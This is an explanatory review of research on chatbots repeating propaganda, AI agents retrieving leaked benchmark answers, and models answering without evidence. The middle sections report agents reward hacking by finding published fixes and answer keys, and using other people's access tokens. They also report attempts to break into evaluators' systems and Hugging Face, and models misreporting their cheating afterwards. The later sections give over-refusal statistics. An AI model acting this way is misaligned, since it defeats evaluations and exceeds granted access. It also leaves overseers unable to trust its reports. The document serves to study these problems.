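Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. Much of the debate is about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites in early 2025 that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. One estimate put its output at 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concludes in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network floods the web in order to influence AI. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence for this and instead blame data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources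 cover.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found Pravda links at fairly similar rates but reported very different rates of false answers. Much of that gap probably comes from how the prompts were worded. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards, and another third assumed the false claim was true. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and requested a yes or no answer. They complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts and counted some answers as false even though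 the chatbot had urged caution.

The wording of a question may affect whether chatbots cite unreliable pages. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's network Truth Social, six of ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened, many of them citing Pravda articles. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, no answer linked to a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). In November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed the claim in an informal check published by UTS (2025), an Australian university.

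NewsGuard's design can show that chatbots repeat these claims and cite these sites, but not that flooding is the reason, because NewsGuard did not compare claims the network had spread widely with similar claims it had not spread widely. The evidence linking the false answers to Pravda is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda article that spread one. But two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so some of the other false answers may also have come from Pravda.

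Alyukov and colleagues reason that if flooding worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all sorts of questions. But all 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. General questions that the mainstream press had covered well, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. This is reasonable evidence that Pravda links appear where reliable coverage is thin, though the comparison includes only three general questions. Some of the narrow questions also copied details from Pravda's own stories, so their close match to those stories may have mattered as much as the lack of reliable coverage.

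The study by Alyukov and colleagues explains the links to Pravda sites better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. The researchers call their work preliminary and accept that a campaign could target data voids on purpose.

The two explanations are compatible, as Riddle also argues. A propaganda page can reach an answer only if it exists and better pages don't displace it. Flooding makes it likely that a page exists for almost any obscure claim, and in a void there are few reliable pages to displace it. NPR reported that a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are abundant and reliable ones are scarce. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment with invented topics, one page was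 often enough, so a void can be exploited without flooding. But every topic in the experiment was a void, so it can't show whether flooding would work against good coverage. Testing that would require varying both the number of false pages and the amount of reliable coverage on the same topic.

Web access had mixed effects. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard classifies every answer as a repeated false claim, a refusal or a correct rebuttal, so rebuttals must have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that over that year chatbots gained web access and their makers updated them to decline fewer questions.

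More recent figures are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 state-backed falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. None of the questions was designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. Google called such questions "rare" and not typical of normal use. The tests used different claims and wordings, so these figures don't show a clear trend.

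### What "unintended" means when nobody has named the sources

The operator of a web search assistant, usually the company that sells it, has no list of intended documents and lets a ranking system choose the sources. If every page that system returns counts as intended, then Germain's joke was as legitimate a source as an encyclopedia. Microsoft came close to this position when it told NPR that its AI answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

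Other companies have committed to more. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, which call for "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic said it designs Claude to provide accurate and reliable information. It makes sense to hold the companies to these statements and treat a page as an unintended source when it falls short of the operator's published standard. By that standard, the hot-dog ranking was an unintended source for ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had never excluded Germain's website.

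Google's spam policy prohibits attempts to deceive, so it doesn't cover forum jokes or honest mistakes. These can still be a bad basis for an answer.

Whether a source is suitable also depends on what the assistant uses it for. A Pravda site is a good source for what pro-Kremlin outlets are claiming, but not for whether the claims are true. In NPR's test, ChatGPT's answer to a question about a petition against Taiwan's president included a warning that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI's answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

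A business that switches on public web search in its own assistant has the same problem. Unless it restricts the assistant to a list of permitted sites, it relies on a ranking system it can't inspect. Marc Faddoul, director of the auditing group AI Forensics, criticised the opacity of these systems in an interview for *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026). He also suggested that publicity about Pravda may be helping it. Many search engines rank a page higher when other sites link to it, so articles that link to Pravda to expose it could raise its ranking.

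## When do AI agents find answers in places the task did not intend?

An assistant that searches once has to answer from whatever the search returns, but an agent can keep looking. If it can browse the web and run code, it may look in places its operator never considered. Tests show this most clearly, because the designer knows how the agent should reach the answer.

### Why an agent may use any source it can reach

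Developers train many agents by trial and error on tasks whose results software can check. For coding agents, they often use a real bug that somebody fixed years ago. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and earns a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. The tests check only whether the code works, so an agent that copies the published fix earns the same reward as one that works out the repair, and training reinforces both, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026).

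Two developers have seen agents find answers in unintended places during training. The *MiMo-V2.6* technical report (2026) describes agents that found a newer copy of the code online and reconstructed the fix from it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that agents found many new ways to reach published fixes in the later stages of training. The Qwen developers then improved their block on this access, and a manual check suggested that it worked.

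Gui gave models 20 hard bug-fixing tasks in an environment with no internet connection and no trace of the later fixes. Nearly every model searched for the fixes anyway, usually after making an honest attempt and getting stuck. The searches started with the project's version history and sometimes spread to the whole computer. Gui concludes that models learned this shortcut from training environments that leaked answers. The experiment alone can't prove that, since a stuck human programmer may also look for an existing fix, but the two developers' reports make it more plausible.

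Instructions against shortcuts help only sometimes. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model cheated on 50% of a set of deliberately impossible coding tasks when given minimal instructions, and on 23% when told to report unreasonable tasks instead. However, *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that prompts stressing valid methods did not reliably reduce cheating. Across all its conditions, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts were that the agent had cheated.

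### Finding the test's own answers online

Test designers often publish their questions and answers so that other researchers can repeat the test. An agent with web access may then find them while taking the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "search-time contamination" for cases where a search returns material from the test itself that gives clues to an answer. This can affect even a model that never saw the test in training.

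Researchers at the data company Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions by experts. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, which tests short facts, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer but submitted the one from the dataset instead.

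Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again, to check whether questions with copies online were just easier. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. There were so few of them that this would change a whole benchmark's score by at most about half a percentage point. That could still matter on Humanity's Last Exam, where a one-point difference can change the ranking.

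The 3% figure is rough because the check looked for the benchmark's name in Hugging Face web addresses, so it missed copies on other sites and didn't confirm that a page showed the answer. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also examined what the pages contained. They distinguish three grades of leakage:

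- Benchmark metadata: the search results include pages about the test, for example with its name or question numbers.
- Question context: a page contains the question's wording or the article behind it, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer: a page contains both the question and its answer.

Researchers ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. It found explicit answers to about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, but to nearly a quarter of those in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. Only explicit answers reliably helped the agent. In MedMCQA, its answer was right 19% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 79% of the time one step later, although the researchers counted steps with no answer as wrong. On five of the six benchmarks, finding only metadata was associated with slower progress towards the right answer,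 perhaps because the agent searched longest on the hardest questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). It is probably too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149. Unless the researchers' detector missed others, explicit answers could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may be because the other 72 questions were easier.

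Leaks can also be common without changing the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

Whether a source is acceptable depends on the test. Another agent, Valyu, retrieved no leaked MedQA answers, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed articles.

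### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp test

An agent may find a leaked answer while researching the subject of a question, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes searched for the test itself. Anthropic was testing it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In one set-up, a coordinating agent divided the work among several others. Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that an improved check had found 11 answers in this set-up that came from leaked benchmark material.

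Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking in two runs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It began with ordinary searches for the answer, in one case across twelve languages. After hundreds of these failed, it analysed the question, which was so specific that it seemed artificial. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the question had no answer and was testing whether an AI would admit this. The model then went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, and obtained the answer key, rather than reporting that it had found nothing. In one run it checked the answer with a normal web search, and in the other it submitted the answer without this check.

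In another 16 runs, the model tried the same strategy but failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it switched entirely from searching for the answer to searching for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer.

The Decoder puts the rate of such cases at 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one. Based on Anthropic's figures, these rates appear to cover all the unintended solutions, because 11 and 3 out of 1,266 give those percentages, whereas 18 runs would be 1.4%. The two rates also may not be comparable, because the three single-agent cases are only the ones that an earlier check had missed.

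When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still got 8 right. Its multi-agent score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made a similar correction for a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 5 of its 11 affected questions right without the leaks.

Anthropic does not consider the behaviour a security problem, because nobody had restricted the model's search. But even without a rule against it, a student who recognises an exam question would know that looking up the mark scheme defeats the purpose of the exam.

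### Leaks with and without internet access

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old test records for similar cases. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when a model solves a task using information that the test designer did not intend it to use and that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates.

CAISI allowed internet access on some tasks so that agents could install the software they needed, but some agents also used it to find solutions. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found published walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, o3 looked up newer versions of the code that already included the fix.

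Agents can also find solutions without internet access. The version history supplied with a project may include later changes, and test designers may leave solution files behind. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

Successful cases were rare. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's overview of the findings, Hamin and Edelman report that leaked solutions accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records. But these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

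Some later models did this far more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on another set of bugs, SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but the finding also reflected poorly on its own model, Composer 2.5, whose score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

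Retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but the score fell by only 14. The model could apparently have fixed most of those bugs by itself, just as Opus 4.6 could answer most of the affected BrowseComp questions without the leaks.

The newest models don't continue the upward trend. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked the SWE-bench Pro tasks that models passed for confirmed cheating. One common way of cheating was to read the published fix in the version history.

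| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because some models may have had less access to the version history or the internet than others.

### What carries over to ordinary use

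These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because old bugs and exam questions have published answers and most questions at work don't. Employers also usually want an existing solution if there is one, such as a fix that another programmer has already written. Jain accepts that some tests rightly give agents broad access.

Agents' tendency to search elsewhere when the intended sources are insufficient may well carry over to other tasks, and it matters whenever the operator cares how the agent reached its answer. Suppose a company asks an agent to recalculate last quarter's sales from the original invoices, as an independent check on the finance team's figure. Some invoices are missing, so the agent should report the gap. Instead, it reports the finance team's figure, which it could have found in three ways.

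The agent might have found the figure by chance, because a search for invoices also returned a draft of the quarterly report. The search was acceptable, but the agent should have set the figure aside or disclosed its source.

The agent might have searched for the figure deliberately, using only permitted tools, as agents did in the BrowseComp runs where they looked for the answer key. Deliberate searches can be hard to distinguish from legitimate research. Under a grading instruction reproduced in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), the grader must decide whether the network supplied the answer itself or "the knowledge to work it out". Deliberate searches are also harder to prevent than chance discoveries, since an agent that finds one route closed can try another. In one repair, Luo and colleagues removed a protected solution from the version history, but an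 agent then read protected material from a copy elsewhere in one of seven new attempts.

Or the agent might have entered a place that was off limits, for example by opening the finance team's restricted folder with someone else's login. Something similar happened when Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 for ordinary work. The model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it, so it used a Slack access token it found on the computer to query a Slack bot from its user's account. This case is borderline because staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions. In a clearer case, the model used a misplaced GitHub token that it knew belonged to a different person. Anthropic's monitoring, which covered about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work, found only occasional incidents like these.

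Tests have produced more serious cases. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to access the institute's own test systems, but failed. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR.

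### Why a correct answer can hide all of this

The agent's sales figure matches the finance team's, and the company will take the match as confirmation regardless of how the agent obtained its figure. If the finance team made a mistake, the agent has repeated it.

Test scores can also mislead when agents find the solutions online. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes an agent that accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token, downloaded the solution from the benchmark's public repository and passed. An automated judge flagged 24 of the 500 audited passes (4.8%) as cheating. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose solutions are available online, now score such passes as zero and require a record of the agent's steps for every pass.

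An agent can even pass a task without finding the evidence. Luo and colleagues describe one that opened a web page about famous artworks but received only the opening words and none of the list it needed. It still gave an artwork's position on the list, claimed that the article stated this directly, and received full credit.

An agent's own account of how it got an answer is unreliable. Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An operator who needs to know where an answer came from therefore has to check the record of the agent's searches and actions.

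## How often do systems answer when the evidence is missing?

Researchers can deliberately provoke the kind of error the agent made when it gave an artwork's position on a list it had never received. They withhold the evidence for a question and count how often a model answers anyway. The results range from about 3% to 99%, depending on the model, the kind of gap in the evidence and what the researchers count as a failure. These percentages cover only questions that lacked evidence. Unsupported answers would make up a much smaller share of the total in ordinary use if most questions there have enough evidence.

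### Results from 2024

Joren and colleagues tested four models released in 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Gemma 27B. They used questions from three public datasets and instructed the models to answer only from the search results supplied. Another model labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 test examples. A language model then compared each response with the accepted answers and classified it as correct, wrong or an abstention, such as "I don't know".

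The models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attributed most of this to what the models had memorized during training, because they also answered many questions correctly with no documents. Sometimes this memory filled a gap in an incomplete passage. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described the title as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

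Adding documents made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decline is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer.

More worryingly, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context, according to Rashtchian and Juan. These figures describe one model from 2024, but Chen and colleagues quote them without naming it, which makes them look like a general result. The questions with insufficient context may also have been harder than the rest.

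Two smaller models in the same study behaved differently. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, adding documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers only from 20.8% to 26.8%, while its correct answers rose from 2.8% to 19.6%. Mistral 7B's wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. These figures don't contradict Gemma's, because they combine questions where the documents contained enough evidence with questions where they didn't, and a search can reduce wrong answers overall while increasing them on the second group.

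### Models told to reply "unanswerable"

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a test in which they told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models had between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, small enough for many organisations to run themselves. Each received 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, drawn evenly from six datasets.

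| Model (year of release) | Answered without sufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (2024) | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta (2023) | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M (2024) | 99.3% | 0.3% |

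The other four models answered between 55.3% and 68.0% of the questions that lacked evidence.

A model can do well on unanswerable questions by refusing often. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer unanswerable questions than Qwen3-8B, but it also refused nearly three times as many answerable ones. Llama-3.2-1B abstained on 18.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence and 12.7% of those with it, so the evidence had little effect on whether it abstained.

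Some of the refusals may have been justified. Chen and colleagues cut each passage off at 1,600 characters, which could have removed the answer from some of the contexts they counted as sufficient.

The effect of these rates on an operator depends on how often the search fails. Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000 questions and finds too little evidence for 100 of them. At Phi-4's rates, it would give 40 unsupported answers and refuse about 165 questions it could have answered. At SmolLM2's rates, it would refuse only about three answerable questions but answer 99 of the 100 it should have declined.

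The share of questions without enough evidence varies widely between tests. It was 1.8% in Do Rosario and colleagues' test of commercial systems, but 55.4% for the MuSiQue questions that Joren and colleagues used.

### Less obvious gaps

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, including leading ones from 2024 and the first half of 2025. It started with questions that strong models could already answer from the supplied passages, then used language models to alter the question or the passage according to one of 176 recipes.

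One original question was when the East India Company took control of India, and the passage contained the date 1611. In the altered version, the question mentions only "the company" and the passage has a new sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so a model should reply that the question is ambiguous. Other alterations were mild enough that a careful reader could still answer. These tested whether models refuse answerable questions.

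Four models checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. An expert reviewed 180 items from each of the two resulting sets and accepted 93.1% from the set with one document per question and 88.3% from the set with several.

The table shows how often models answered despite each defect, averaged across the models tested.

| Defect | Example | Answered with one document | Answered with several documents |
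|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be either of two | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| False premise | The question mentions a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | A question about a city's average income, with only two salaries to go on | 5.7% | 52.8% |
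| Opinion wanted, only facts supplied | Which of two paintings is more beautiful, given their dimensions | 9.5% | 33.3% |

Models given one document nearly always detected that information was missing, but those given several answered anyway more than half the time. The number of documents may not be the only cause, because the multi-document set also had more complex questions from a different source. But Muhamed and colleagues found that irrelevant passages could mislead a model. In one case, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport distracted models from a passage about credit charges.

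The main score in RefusalBench is stricter than these figures because a model had to reply with the code for the right defect, and an abstention with the wrong code counted as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score with one document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score at 47.4%.

This score makes the models look worse than they would to a user. With one document, they declined to answer about 94% of the questions that needed a different level of detail, but chose the right code for only 7.6%. They usually labelled the problem as missing information instead. A user who wanted the city's average income would find that reply almost as helpful as the correct one.

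Models also refused many questions that were still answerable, about 34% with one document and 46% with several. GPT-4o was an extreme case. With one document, it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

The models were also overconfident. When Muhamed and colleagues asked for a confidence level, the models gave the highest one for more than 73% of responses, although only 40% to 69% were right. Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused about three times as accurately as the 8-billion-parameter version, but the refusal accuracy of the older Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% at every size. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

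Both winners, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, were among the four models that wrote and approved the test questions. This may have helped them, because a question was kept only if they agreed with its label. The defects are also artificial, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that real documents can be unreliable in messier ways.

### When caution costs useful answers

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) invented the companies, products and people in the *LIT-RAGBench* questions so that models would get little help from training memory. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese, each with at least eight documents. They then repeated the questions without the relevant documents, leaving only others on related subjects. Six more questions had contradictory or cut-off evidence, for a total of 60 questions on which a model should abstain. They also translated the whole set into English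 and tested 15 models, the newest from August 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was the most cautious. It responded correctly to 57 of the 60 unanswerable questions in Japanese and 58 in English, but it also refused 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 in English, an average of 25.9%. GPT-5, from August 2025, did almost as well on the unanswerable questions, with 54 correct in Japanese and 56 in English, and refused only 6.5% of the answerable ones.

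Judging by these numbers, it seems that a model can be more cautious about unanswerable questions without refusing more answerable ones. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. It failed on 24 of the 60 unanswerable questions in Japanese and refused 21.3% of the answerable ones across the two languages. Itai and colleagues suspect that weak reasoning leads smaller models to abstain when they could have worked out the answer.

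Poorly prepared documents can also cause over-refusal. When a long table was split into several pieces that were out of order, nearly all the models failed to find the right data, and they often abstained even though every piece was there. Repeating the column headings in each piece did not solve the problem.

The test had only three questions whose documents contradicted one another, far too few to estimate a rate. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in all three, while many other models followed one source without checking the rest. RefusalBench provides better evidence because it had 187 contradictory questions with one document, which models answered 12.3% of the time on average, and 239 with several documents, which they answered 44.2% of the time.

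### Missing images and failed tools

Sometimes an entire input is missing, as when a user forgets to attach a photograph. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The o3 model, from April 2025, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was initially more likely than its predecessors to make up an answer when the image was missing, partly because some prompts had strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such an instruction cannot explain that it has no image. Operators who feed a model's output into other software often need a strict format, so they should include a permitted value for "no answer".

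OpenAI also gave GPT-5.2 questions that required browsing while every call to the browsing tool returned an error. In some of OpenAI's coding tests, the model tended to write the whole codebase from scratch when the task did not match the code supplied. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success.

In samples of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses as deceptive. That category is broader than answering without evidence, as it includes invented citations, false reports about tools and answers that express more confidence than the reasoning behind them. Still, the figure shows that the rate on a deliberately impossible test can be very different from the rate in everyday use.

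*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of missing images. The questions covered 20 categories in medicine, science, technical subjects and everyday scenes, and each referred to an image that the researchers had not supplied. A model failed only if it described the image without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the image was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, the models failed more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind common in image tests, most failed 90% to 100% of the time.

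This is hard to reconcile with the 9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. OpenAI asked only about charts, and its figure is for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Either difference could matter, and so could the wording of the questions. A low rate on one set of missing images doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

The invented descriptions sometimes included details as specific as car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image that did not exist, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but overall it named diseases more often. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told they have melanoma.

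Accuracy scores may not reveal that a model is answering without the evidence. Asadi and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on six standard image and video tests with the images and videos removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores, because the likely answer can often be guessed from the wording of the question. As in 2024, when models answered some questions correctly from insufficient context, a good score did not show that the model had used the evidence.

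The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it scored an average of more than ten percentage points higher than radiologists on new questions from the same set. This is partly due to a flaw in the test, whose questions have patterns that a model can learn. But the model also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, which were sometimes indistinguishable from genuine ones.

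### Search products

These experiments test the model separately from the search, but users of a search product depend on both. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every product an excerpt from each article, and asked it to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace, because an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

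Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported in March 2025 that AI search products answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles it was asked to identify, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only product that declined more questions than it answered.

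The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts, but they also gave more wrong answers, largely because they declined less often. A user who noticed only the additional correct answers would think the paid versions were more reliable.

Links often did not help users check an answer. Grok 3's links led to error pages for 154 of the 200 queries. DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. So even a link to a real article could mislead someone who did not compare its text with the excerpt.

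The audit also found that products may have used unintended sources. Some publishers had told the products' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit their sites. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. It may have ignored the block or found the same text on another site. In several cases, products cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News.

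The researchers couldn't see what each search had returned, so the 60% figure may include cases where a product found the right article but misreported it. It therefore doesn't measure how often the products answered without evidence. The researchers also ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation. The clearest finding is that the products seldom admitted they had failed.

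An earlier Tow Center test, published in November 2024, had a similar result for ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT gave 153 partly or entirely wrong answers, and Columbia Journalism Review found only seven answers in which it acknowledged a problem. Both tests are old, and every product in them has since changed. But newer products do not necessarily decline to answer more often, since refusals fell in NewsGuard's tests.

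### Why the rates can't be ranked

Search products failed on 60% of queries, and models described missing images more than 60% of the time. These rates don't show that search products are safer, because the tests differ in what was missing and in what counted as a failure.

| Test | Newest models | What was missing | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | 2024 | Facts that the supplied passages happened to lack | A wrong answer |
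| Chen and colleagues | April 2025 | Facts absent after a change to the passages or the question | Any answer |
| Muhamed and colleagues | May 2025 | A clear question or consistent, complete evidence | Not naming the right defect |
| Itai and colleagues | August 2025 | Mostly, all the relevant documents | Not abstaining or not pointing out the problem |
| Asadi and colleagues | November 2025 | The image | Describing it without expressing doubt |
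| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | Unknown, as the search was hidden | A wrong article, publisher or link |

The same response can therefore pass one test and fail another. If a model correctly names the author of *Romeo and Juliet* from a biography that doesn't mention the play, Joren and colleagues would count the answer as correct, while Chen and colleagues would count it as a failure to abstain. A model that replies "unanswerable" to the question about a city's average income would satisfy Chen and colleagues, but it would fail in RefusalBench if it gave missing information as the reason.

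Claude Sonnet 4 responded correctly to at least 95% of the unanswerable questions in LIT-RAGBench but scored 36.1% on RefusalBench's multi-document test. In LIT-RAGBench, the relevant documents were usually missing altogether, and any clear abstention counted as correct.

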